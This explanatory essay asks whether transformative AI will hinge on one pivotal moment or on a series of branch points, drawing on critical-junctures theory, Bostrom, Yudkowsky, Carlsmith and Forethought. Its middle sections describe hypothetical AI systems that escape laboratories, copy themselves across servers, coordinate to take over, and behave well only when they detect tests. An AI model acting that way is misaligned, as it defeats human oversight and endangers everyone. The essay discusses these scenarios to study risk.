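# Branch points in AI development: one pivotal moment or many

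## What a branch point is

A branch point is a time when more than one course is open and the course people take makes a lasting difference to what follows. Forecasters who expect transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, disagree about when it will arrive and whether its development has one decisive branch point or many. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, centres on a single choice between racing and slowing down. Other forecasters describe a series of branch points, some already past. Someone who expects a single decisive moment has reason to save money and political influence for it, while someone who expects a series has reason to use them on this year's decisions.

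The same history can often be told as having one branch point or many. In Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, an angel shows a despairing man, George Bailey, how his town would have fared without him. Told that way, the town's history has one turning point, George's birth. In *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty counts several more. George happens to see a pharmacist make a lethal mistake with a prescription. He happens to be present when his little brother falls through the ice. Rescuing him gives George an ear infection that damages his hearing, which keeps him out of the war and at home to run the family savings and loan. When depositors start a run on it, he should already have left on his honeymoon, but he is still in town and stems the panic. Beatty argues that one could rewind the town's history to almost any of these moments,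 let it play again, and often get a very different ending.

Both tellings fit the film, though someone who knew only about the birth would have no reason to watch for the rescue on the ice. The later turning points also depend on the earlier ones, since the rescue leads to the ear infection and neither happens without the birth. Whether a story has one turning point or many therefore depends partly on how much could still have gone differently at the later turns, given how the earlier ones went.

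### Terms from AI forecasting

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most people took this to mean something milder, so Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct them in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable"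 to the Industrial Revolution would look like, even with Karnofsky's examples, such as AI systems that outperform people in a wide range of jobs.

*Transformative AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the definition also concerns effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do. A laboratory could have a system with the necessary abilities for years before society changed that much.

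Several other terms recur in the debate. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, whose connections adjust as the program processes examples. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text; chatbots run on them. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. An actor or AI system has a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead of all others to take control of the world.

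### Three conditions

A branch point is a moment when people could really have taken another course, and when a modest cause, such as one vote, one accident or one official's suggestion, could have tipped the outcome. If only a different economy or a different century could have produced the other course, the event resulted from larger forces, and intervening there would have achieved little. The difference also has to last, so a company's change of supplier is not a branch point if the company changes back within the year.

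Which side of the road people drive on is a simple example of a branch point. The economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars appear more or less all at once. Either side will do at first. Drivers' reactions, dogs running into the road and the position of traffic lights give one side a small lead, which makes it the better choice for the next driver, and eventually everyone drives on it. This is path dependence, a process in which early events change the probability of later outcomes, often because adoption encourages further adoption. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen (2007) reply that in Europe the authorities often had more influence on the outcome than drivers did. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, after some years of uncertainty, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland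 and elsewhere. The modest cause behind a branch point can therefore be many accidents or one decision by somebody with power, and only the decision gives a particular person an occasion to act.

Capoccia and Kelemen recommend that historians judge whether an alternative was live by the "minimal-rewrite rule", which they draw from work by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. It limits speculation to, for example, options that the relevant people had available, considered and narrowly rejected. It also rules out cases where cause and effect lie so far apart that other things would not have stayed equal. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the difference lasts, because the longer an event's claimed effect, the weaker the grounds for saying what would have happened without it. This is a serious problem for claims about AI research in the 1950s. The alternative to a decision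 made three years ago is much easier to reconstruct, but nobody yet knows whether the difference will last.

### Two senses of contingency

An outcome is contingent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Philosophers of biology have argued at length about contingency because of a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some early time, erasing everything that came after, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result. In the article *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), Beatty found two separate claims in this thought experiment.

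Gould's claim about unpredictability is that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes. Few of the many animal forms of the early Cambrian survived the apparent mass extinction that followed. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of the vertebrates. If survival was a matter of chance among equally well-adapted forms, *Pikaia* might have died out in a second run, and humans might never have evolved.

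Causal dependence is the separate claim that an outcome depends on the earlier state of things. Beatty illustrates it with a case where it is missing. A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its final position doesn't show where it started. Whales, by contrast, have no legs, like fish, but still have rudimentary pelvises because their ancestors had four legs. Taken together, Beatty's two claims are that the earlier states in a contingent sequence are necessary for the outcome, or nearly so, but insufficient to bring it about.

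Dependence in this sense can reach back to any earlier state, including the starting point. The philosopher Eric Desjardins has a stricter definition of path dependence, as Marc Ereshefsky and Derek Turner (2019) explain in *Historicity and explanation*. He requires the outcome to vary with the route as well as with the start. His version uses probabilities. Suppose A leads to B with a probability of 0.5, B leads to C with a probability of 0.5, and C can be reached only through B. Starting from A, the probability of C is 0.25. If something early on cuts the probability of reaching B to 0.2, the probability of C falls to 0.1, even though the step from B to C hasn't changed. Once B has happened, the probability of C is 0.5, however unlikely B was.

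An experiment on bacteria brings the two senses together. Richard Lenski and his collaborators started twelve populations of *E. coli* from identical clones and kept them in identical conditions, on a medium containing citrate, which *E. coli* could not metabolise. No population had evolved the ability to do so by 30,000 generations, but one had by 31,500. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and rerun its evolution, and the ability arose repeatedly. As Beatty reads the result, the populations had diverged in an important way before the ability appeared, because this lineage had already become uniquely capable of evolving it.

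Beatty thinks that contingency requires a world in which the past does not determine the future. Ereshefsky and Turner disagree, and their position is more usable for the history of a technology because it rests on what people can know. A historian can then trace turning points without first settling whether determinism is true. They also deny that a contingent outcome has to be a surprise, since on Desjardins's account an outcome can be highly probable and still depend on what came before. Whether people expected an advance in AI therefore doesn't establish whether it depended on a small cause or an earlier choice.

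### Critical junctures

A branch point is close to what political scientists call a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. The period must be short compared with the process that follows, so a decade may qualify if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the next year. Before and after the juncture, economic, cultural and organisational constraints leave less room for choice.

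This definition excludes tipping points, in which a cause builds up for a long time until it passes a threshold. The visible change may be sudden, but the outcome had been growing steadily more likely, and no brief period gave anyone unusual influence over it. A juncture is also critical only for particular outcomes. A crisis can remake a country's party system without changing its type of regime. An example in AI may be the choice between releasing a model openly, for anyone to download and run, and keeping it behind a company's own service. Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this choice already shapes how AI spreads and who governs it. Yet it might make little difference to how capable the best systems become.

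A critical juncture need not produce any change. If people could have changed course but considered it and decided against it, restoring the old order was only one of the possible outcomes. Scholars disagree about this. David Collier and Gerardo Munck's volume *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* counts a juncture as critical only if it leaves an identifiable legacy of change, which helps to stop researchers from tracing causes back endlessly. The wider definition seems better for AI, because a list of branch points that contained only changes would omit every occasion on which people nearly changed course but didn't. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that selecting cases this way biases the findings. A branch point must still make a lasting difference, but the difference is between the course people took and the one they rejected, even if they chose to leave things alone.

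Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures for comparing junctures. The probability jump is the rise in an outcome's probability from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level afterwards, and it counts for more if that level is close to 1. Temporal leverage is the length of the juncture's effects relative to the length of the juncture itself. They take the logarithm of this ratio because events in the distant past would otherwise always score highest. On these measures, the last dramatic event before an outcome is often a poor candidate for the pivotal one. A decision made years before the outcome that raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6 can be more critical than one made a few hours before that raised it from 0.9 to 0.95.

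Germany in January 1933 scores high on both. Capoccia and Kelemen rely on the historian Henry Ashby Turner, who traced what about a dozen men did in the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. Turner held that Germany could no longer return to full democracy but could still have become a military regime, and that these men were free to decide as they wished. Their decisions over one month led to a regime that lasted twelve years, a ratio of 144 to 1.

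Capoccia and Kelemen count an obscure clause in the 1958 Treaty of Rome as a critical juncture, but doubt that the famous court rulings that followed deserve the name. The clause, Article 177, lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. It brought the court a large flow of cases and gave national judges and litigants their own reasons to use European law, and over the following decades the treaties became something close to a constitution. That change also required the court's landmark rulings of 1963 and 1964, which established the supremacy of European law and let individuals rely on it directly. But the court had a constant motive to make such rulings and a steady supply of cases in which to make them, so if it had not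 made them then, it might well have done so a few years later.

They present the scores as an aid to argument and do not suggest that historians calculate them. Nobody can measure the probability of a military regime in Germany in 1933. The effects of recent AI have also had only a few years to unfold, so any estimate of the temporal leverage of a turn since 2012 depends largely on a forecast.

### What "a single pivotal moment" can mean

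Someone who predicts a single pivotal moment for AI may mean that capability will jump, perhaps through an intelligence explosion; that one company, state or AI system will gain a decisive strategic advantage; or that the long-run outcome will become fixed (lock-in). A forecaster can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and each needs different evidence. For instance, a trend line may show a jump in capability, but it cannot show that the result is irreversible.

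The events could also happen at different times. Suppose that AI systems take over most AI research and their capabilities jump within a year. If three developers reach that stage within weeks of one another, none of them may be able to control the others. Governments might then bargain for a decade before they build institutions that nobody can undo. In that case, the jump and the lock-in happen ten years apart, and nobody ever gains a decisive advantage. A group can also gain power without keeping it permanently. Hitler's regime dominated Germany but lasted only twelve years.

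A transformation might also be locked in years before anyone lives through it. Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036. Muehlhauser adds in a note that the full impact did not have to arrive by then, as long as there was a decent chance that it would be more or less "locked" in. Whether the transformation would be good or bad could still be open at that point. The point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, may pass before the outcome is visible.

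Jedlička reverses the usual order. He separates the technological singularity, a threshold in AI development, from a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect that threshold. Mass mobilisation or political upheaval could come first and redirect AI development or stop it. If it stopped AI development, the decisive turn would be the social one, and the technological singularity would never happen. His historical parallels, such as the Luddites' attacks on power looms, show only that such resistance is possible, and he concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived.

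Four views of how transformative AI arrives differ over which of these things will happen and how close together. One view is that a single decisive transition, over a short period, will settle most of how transformative AI turns out. Others expect a series of consequential branch points, each of which changes the options available at the next. Gradualists expect human influence to shift and harms to build up without crossing any threshold, so no particular date will account for the outcome. The convergence view holds that different paths lead to much the same outcome, so even real choices along the way affect the timing more than the result.

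## The case for one decisive transition

People who expect a single decisive transition usually argue that AI systems will start to improve themselves, that the first to do so will outpace every rival, and that nobody will then be able to correct a mistake in its aims. The statistician I. J. Good made the case for self-improvement in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected it to control of the world in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued at length that humanity could not recover from the first serious mistake.

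### From self-improvement to control of the world

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

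Good's argument shows that improvement could feed on itself, but it leaves the speed open. If each improvement made the next one ten times as hard to find, the process would soon slow to a crawl. Bostrom dealt with speed in his book *Superintelligence*. He took the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) improves to be the design effort going into it, or "optimisation power" (O), divided by the difficulty of improving it, or "recalcitrance" (R):

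dI/dt = O / R

At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Past a crossover point, the system does most of the work on itself, so O rises with I. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. If it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low near the human level, partly because a system that had just learned to read with understanding could quickly absorb much of what people have written.

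The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the generation time, the time taken to go once round the loop, to fall rapidly towards zero. Suppose that each generation takes six months and squares the capability of the one before, starting from 2. After two years, capability stands at 65,536. Capability grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. If experiments or training runs keep the generation time from shrinking, an explosion could still be very fast, but people would have some months between generations.

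The faster AI improves, the more power a project could gain from a given lead over its rivals. Bostrom reasoned that if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish the transition before any other begins, whereas if this takes decades, several projects are likely to go through it together. A six-month lead makes a project about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A large enough lead would give the project a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom thought this could lead to a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

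An actor with such an advantage might not use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to take over the world. Bostrom responded to this precedent by arguing that human organisations hold back partly because their members disagree or don't want to gamble everything, and that an AI system might have fewer such reasons.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend, has to work on the "first critical try" (quoted in Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, 2024). He argued that at some level of intelligence, a system with the wrong aims would kill everyone, so people could not learn from the failure and try again. He thinks the problem can be solved, and expects that with unlimited retries people would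 find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He also grants that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand.

This claim doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. A system could reach the lethal level of capability after decades of slow progress, and the first mistake at that level would be just as irreversible.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system vastly more intelligent than people. The post compares alignment to three projects that failed despite serious preparation.

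The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. NASA's engineers had built the lander to accept software updates by radio in case something went wrong after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky's point is that a means of correcting errors can itself fail, leaving engineers no way to fix a lander they can't reach.

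NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. Yudkowsky says that this knowledge explains why the mission came close to succeeding, but it didn't prevent the failure.

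France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, using what it had learned in the First World War. Its commanders expected a German force to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, long enough for them to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell before it could act on what it had learned from the mistake.

Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that a war consists of many battles, and that a country can survive losing most of them. He answers that a company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders usually have only one chance to make the business succeed before the money runs out. People might likewise recover from many failures with individual AI systems and still have only one chance at the larger task. He treats a plan to have several superintelligences police one another as part of the same attempt,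 because nobody could try again if the plan failed.

The analogies are good evidence that experienced organisations can fail when they have one attempt, but weaker evidence that the necessary knowledge was out of reach. Yudkowsky mentions that the French ignored war games suggesting that Germany could come through the Ardennes, and more careful checking on the ground might have caught the faulty Viking update. He also chose three failures, whereas Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which people got right the first time after practising where less was at stake. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that Germany also had only one attempt in 1940, and it won. The odds of succeeding on a single attempt depend on how hard the task is and how closely people can rehearse it.

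### Points of no return and pivotal acts

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 post, *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*, that people who plan around AI timelines should care most about the point of no return. He meant the day when those trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman system, for example if AI-powered persuasion made public debate impervious to warnings. The Mars Observer probe passed a similar point on a smaller scale when it launched, because nobody could then replace the valve that probably destroyed it eleven months later.

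If Kokotajlo is right, the events that Good and Bostrom describe could come after people have lost the ability to influence them. A donor who saves money for a visible crisis might then find nothing useful to spend it on. People could also lose influence gradually over several years, which would make any date for the point of no return somewhat arbitrary.

A good outcome might also need a decisive step. Even if one developer aligned its first dangerous system, another could build a misaligned one soon afterwards. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that the leading developer must carry out a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. He also thinks that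 no system too weak to be dangerous could carry one out, so on his account the developer would have to rely on a system that could kill everyone if it had the wrong aims.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected to this plan in two posts from 2022. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he argued that a laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals by force gives everyone else reason to distrust it, which damages cooperation long before the laboratory can act. In *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, he accepted that humanity may need to change course but proposed that many people and institutions do it through many separate acts, which he calls a pivotal process. For instance, researchers might demonstrate a hazard, and legislators convinced by the demonstration might then restrain every developer.

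A pivotal act and a pivotal process could both lead to a world in which nobody builds a catastrophic system, but only the act requires one actor to gain overwhelming power. Critch admits that involving more people makes coordination harder. A process also takes time, and Yudkowsky expected that five other actors would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the interval is that short, most of a pivotal process would have to happen before anyone has a dangerous system.

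### Whether there has to be a critical try

Yudkowsky assumes that AI will at some point be able to kill everyone. Carlsmith examines whether that has to happen. He dates the first critical try to the moment when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. From then on, human survival depends on what the systems choose to do, because they could take over if they tried. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

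An AI agent would have a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. Arguments about the first critical try usually assume that one agent will have this advantage, but Carlsmith thinks this isn't inevitable and that people should work to prevent it. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough relative to each agent, with power spread widely and defensive technology continually improving. That would be difficult if an agent could copy and improve itself very quickly, or if it started far ahead.

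Spreading power among many AI systems has its own danger. A company may need a superintelligent program to protect it from a superintelligent hacker, and a country may need an AI-run military to defend itself against another country's. If people can restrain agent A only with the help of agents B, C and D, the four together may be able to take over. If they are also able to coordinate, they have what Carlsmith calls a coordination advantage. People could delay this by relying more on tools they can verify and on AI systems that don't act as agents, or by preventing the agents from communicating privately. Carlsmith doubts that such barriers would hold against highly superintelligent agents. If development continues unabated, he thinks some group of agents will likely gain this advantage eventually, and that there will therefore be a first critical try of this kind.

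People could also lose control to agents that never cooperate. One agent might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across server farms in one country, and a few days later another, unaware of the first, might do the same elsewhere. Enough escapes within a short time could be too many for people to contain, even if the agents were fighting one another. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage. A war or natural disaster might also give many agents the same opportunity at once, or one agent's open rebellion might encourage others to rebel. He considers this advantage the hardest of the four to avoid, because cutting communication between agents would not prevent it. He finds it plausible that people will eventually reach this kind of critical try.

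In a long-term correlation advantage, humanity would lose control even if the agents sought power at widely separated times. This would be more dangerous than the short-term version, because the agents would not have to act at nearly the same time, but it is also easier to prevent. If six months pass between two escapes, people have time to contain one agent and recover full control before dealing with the other. They can therefore avoid a critical try of this kind if they notice each escape and use the time between them well.

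A world that prevented any unilateral advantage would therefore probably still face a critical try. Unlike Bostrom's argument, this version doesn't need one project to have a large lead. Close competition could even bring a coordination advantage sooner, since each competitor has a reason to hand more of its defence to AI. The moment may also be hard to date. Carlsmith notes that each new system might have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last, with no clear point where one gained the advantage.

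### How much people can learn beforehand

How worrying a critical try is depends on the chance of failure. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. This is a critical try because the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because the chance is tiny. With AI, the chance of failure depends heavily on what people can learn from weaker systems.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the separate claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected them to learn a lot by trial and error, much as in ordinary research and development. In his view, the lack of retries makes the institutional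 problem far harder, because nothing forces developers to solve alignment before they go ahead. He thought it had a smaller effect on the scientific problem.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky responds to the objection that people can learn from experiments on earlier systems. He denies having claimed that they can learn nothing and says the question is whether they can learn enough. He argues that any experiment people can survive uses a system that cannot kill them, and that a system that reasons correctly will know this. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether they would steal a billion, because even if their character never changes, they can work out when stealing would pay.

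In the discussion below the post, Kokotajlo adds that this sets AI apart from nearly every other branch of engineering. Unlike a rocket, an AI system might try to work out whether it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about what it will do once it runs a company's research. Developers also tend to change several things at once between models, so the system that matters may differ from everything they have tested.

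Sam Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2022 that AI systems may behave deceptively before they can do so competently, which would give people some chances to practise. In the 2026 discussion, he describes some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability and expects that preparation with weaker systems can lower it substantially. Part of that preparation is to have the weaker systems do alignment research. The space-probe analogies leave this out, since no earlier probe could help design the Mars Observer. But people would have to judge research from systems they do not fully trust.

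By 2026 both sides accept that a critical failure would be final and that people will learn something beforehand. They disagree about how much of that knowledge will still apply at the critical point, and nobody in the exchange offers a way to measure it. Gradual progress alone does not settle the matter in Christiano's favour, because small steps help only if the danger first appears in a survivable form. Another commenter argues that someone who feared a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere would gain little by testing one at a tenth of its yield and then one at a fifth. The most relevant evidence would be how well alignment methods developed on one generation of models work on the next, though even an excellent record would cover only models that could not yet take over.

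### Several critical tries in a row

One commenter objects that extinction is always irreversible, so calling AI a one-shot problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction risk. A reply defines a critical try more narrowly, as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails but there is time to send another, the first mission was not a critical try, even though the asteroid imposes a deadline. Launching a superintelligence with the wrong aims would be a critical try, because it could stop people from ever building another.

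Even then, there could be more than one critical try. Another commenter imagines that people spot an asteroid ten years ahead and stop it with nuclear weapons. A similar one then appears with only six months' warning, and later one too large for all the world's nuclear weapons to stop. Each asteroid poses a new problem, and failing to stop any of them would be final. So even if a mistake would be irreversible, there may be more than one moment at which people could make it. Carlsmith also says more critical tries might follow the first, for instance when someone builds a still more powerful system.

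Kokotajlo expects several decisive transitions during an intelligence explosion, because each generation of AI systems would build and test the next, and an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor. These transitions would end once a generation found an alignment method that worked for all later ones, but he thinks the first systems able to deceive their developers could not yet find one quickly.

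The total risk depends heavily on the number of tries. With two independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 56%. Later tries would be less risky if people, or the AI systems working for them, learned from each success. If the risks were 1/3, 1/10 and 1/100, the total chance of failure over three tries would be about 41%, and most of it would come from the first. The transition would then have one moment that mattered far more than the others. If the risk stayed at one in three, the total would be about 70%, and no single try would dominate.

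Kokotajlo suggests that people could also reduce the number of critical tries. If tests were realistic and systems could be kept from recognising them, deployment would no longer be the first try under such conditions. Monitoring, layers of redundancy and rewards for AI systems that cooperate could make a failure survivable, so the try would no longer be critical.

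## The case for a series of branch points

Kokotajlo expects several decisive transitions, all of which depend on whether people can align the next generation of AI systems. Others expect a longer and more varied series of branch points. They think AI will change economies, armies, science and public debate before anyone builds a superintelligence. Each change will affect who holds power, what people believe and which tools they have, so earlier choices will alter the conditions under which people make the final one.

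Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, makes this argument in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). Its candidates for the first large change include faster medical research, mass unemployment, much more centralised control of armies, and personalised misinformation. Forethought grants that some would matter much less than others in isolation, but their importance comes largely from how they affect what follows.

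### Three possible orders

Forethought compares three hypothetical paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and people suddenly face extremely advanced systems that may be out of control. Governments and other institutions are still much as they are today. The most useful preparation is for automating safety research, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown that would stretch out the dangerous period. Most other problems can wait until superintelligent AI can help with them. This path is close to the single transition that Good and Bostrom described.

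In a "turbocharged economy", AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth in many industries. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. Some people become billionaires or trillionaires, while many others lose their jobs. An intelligence explosion begins only later. By then AI is a much bigger political issue, perhaps after the kind of upheaval Jedlička describes, and different groups may be in power. Plans that need serious political will could become workable, but governments may also have fallen behind private companies. Preparing for this path means writing legal rules for AI agents and making contingency plans in case governments are weak.

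On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it does much else. It runs in the background of platforms people already use and increasingly determines what they see and trust. If this goes well, decision-makers will understand their situation far better than anyone can now, and large-scale coordination may become feasible. If it goes badly, AI assistants will mislead many of the people who rely on them. Forethought would prepare by finding ways to measure how trustworthy AI tools are.

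A project's value can depend heavily on which path AI development takes. Suppose a donor pays to teach today's legislators about AI. After a silent explosion, many of those legislators might still be in office when the lessons mattered, but in a turbocharged economy, voters might have replaced them years earlier.

Forethought is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be, though it leans towards changes in how people reason and coordinate coming early. In a note to the newsletter edition, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, it concedes that the changes will overlap and may build up continuously. The thresholds in its three stories are therefore a simplification.

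### Whether people can change the order

Forethought suggests the order may be "pretty malleable". Funders could invest more in some technologies than in others, and governments could speed up or slow down adoption. Forethought thinks the silent explosion looks unusually dangerous because superintelligence would arrive before people had better tools for coordination or safety research. If that path is likely but not inevitable, speeding up AI applications that contribute little to superintelligence could help.

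The article gives no historical case of anyone deliberately reordering technologies in this way. One difficulty is that the same general-purpose model can run a forecasting tool and write code for AI research, so money spent on the model speeds up both. Money spent on getting officials to use forecasting tools is less likely to speed up AI research.

People could also accept the order of the changes and try to make the early ones go well. Forethought thinks they may have more influence over early changes than later ones, because only people alive before the first transformation can work on it. Later changes will attract more attention, and AI systems may eventually do so much work on them that today's efforts make little difference. Early changes should also be easier to predict. But Forethought does not recommend that everyone work on the earliest change, since small transformations tend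 to come before large ones and some later problems need years of preparation.

Its evidence on prediction is mixed. The newsletter edition quotes a 1991 enthusiast for hypertext, the system of linked documents on which the web runs, who thought it would struggle to reach as many readers as serious books, let alone newspapers. If a technology's supporters could be so wrong about its near future, a forecast of which AI transformation will come first deserves little confidence.

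Some people would concentrate only on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Forethought says they are implicitly betting on something close to the silent explosion. They might argue that AGI will come too fast for other changes to happen first, or that their work matters more on a path that few others are preparing for. Forethought responds to the argument about speed that existing systems already seem close to ones that could transform parts of society. About a billion people were using chatbots every week within roughly three years of ChatGPT's launch. That figure shows that adoption can be fast, but it doesn't measure how much users' lives or institutions have changed.

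Forethought accepts the logic of preparing for a neglected path but finds the specific proposals underwhelming, which it admits is a subjective judgement. It objects that people favour the silent explosion partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed, though it doesn't think that concentrating on this path is clearly wrong.

### Many challenges in one decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect branch points to come much closer together. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate this would take a 600-fold increase in total research effort over the decade, or nearly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched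 human effort. That leaves a wide margin for slow experiments and scarce equipment, although the estimate still assumes that extra thinking can make up for much of what laboratories lack.

Such a decade would bring what they call "grand challenges", developments whose handling significantly affects how well the future goes. An AI takeover is one of them, and the list is long:

- New weapons could include engineered pathogens and insect-sized drones. One drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.
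- An automated army and civil service could free a dictator from the need for human supporters, who can desert.
- Governments could use AI to enforce a treaty or constitution indefinitely, even if everyone came to regret it.
- Legislators would have to decide what rights AI systems should have. A rule of one vote per copy would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest.
- The first country or company to build industry in space could turn a temporary lead into an overwhelming one without fighting anybody.
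- AI could make public reasoning much better, through fact-checking and forecasting, or much worse, through persuasion.

They add the opportunity to share enormous wealth, and developments that nobody has yet imagined.

These challenges also interact. Legal rights might give AI systems less reason to seize power, or might put them in a stronger position to do so. Better forecasting could help governments with almost every other challenge. The result therefore depends on which challenge people face first and how they handle it.

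Faster change makes each choice harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help, but people would still think at their usual pace, and elections would still be held every few years.

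People living through a decade like this would have to make separate decisions about weapons, voting rights and space, and could get some right and others wrong. In hindsight, the decade could still look like a single pivotal moment, and it might even meet Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture.

### Why early choices can matter more

The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, gives one reason why an early choice should have more influence than a similar one made later. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The colours could stand for rival technologies, and each draw for a new customer who copies an earlier one.

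The share of red balls eventually settles, but Cécile Mailler explains in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (2023) that it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. At any stage, the expected final share equals the current share, because if a fraction x of the balls are red, the next ball is red with probability x, which keeps the share at x on average.

Before the first draw, the expected final share of red is 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected share rises to 2/3. If it is blue, the share falls to 1/3. If the urn later reaches fifty balls of each colour, the expected share is again 1/2, but the next draw moves it only to 51/101 or 50/101, about 0.505 or 0.495. A red first draw also raises the chance that red ends up with a majority from 50% to 75%, whereas a red draw at fifty of each raises it from 50% to only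 about 54%.

The first draw matters more than later ones only because the urn is nearly empty at that point. Every ball in the urn has the same chance of being drawn, no matter when it was added.

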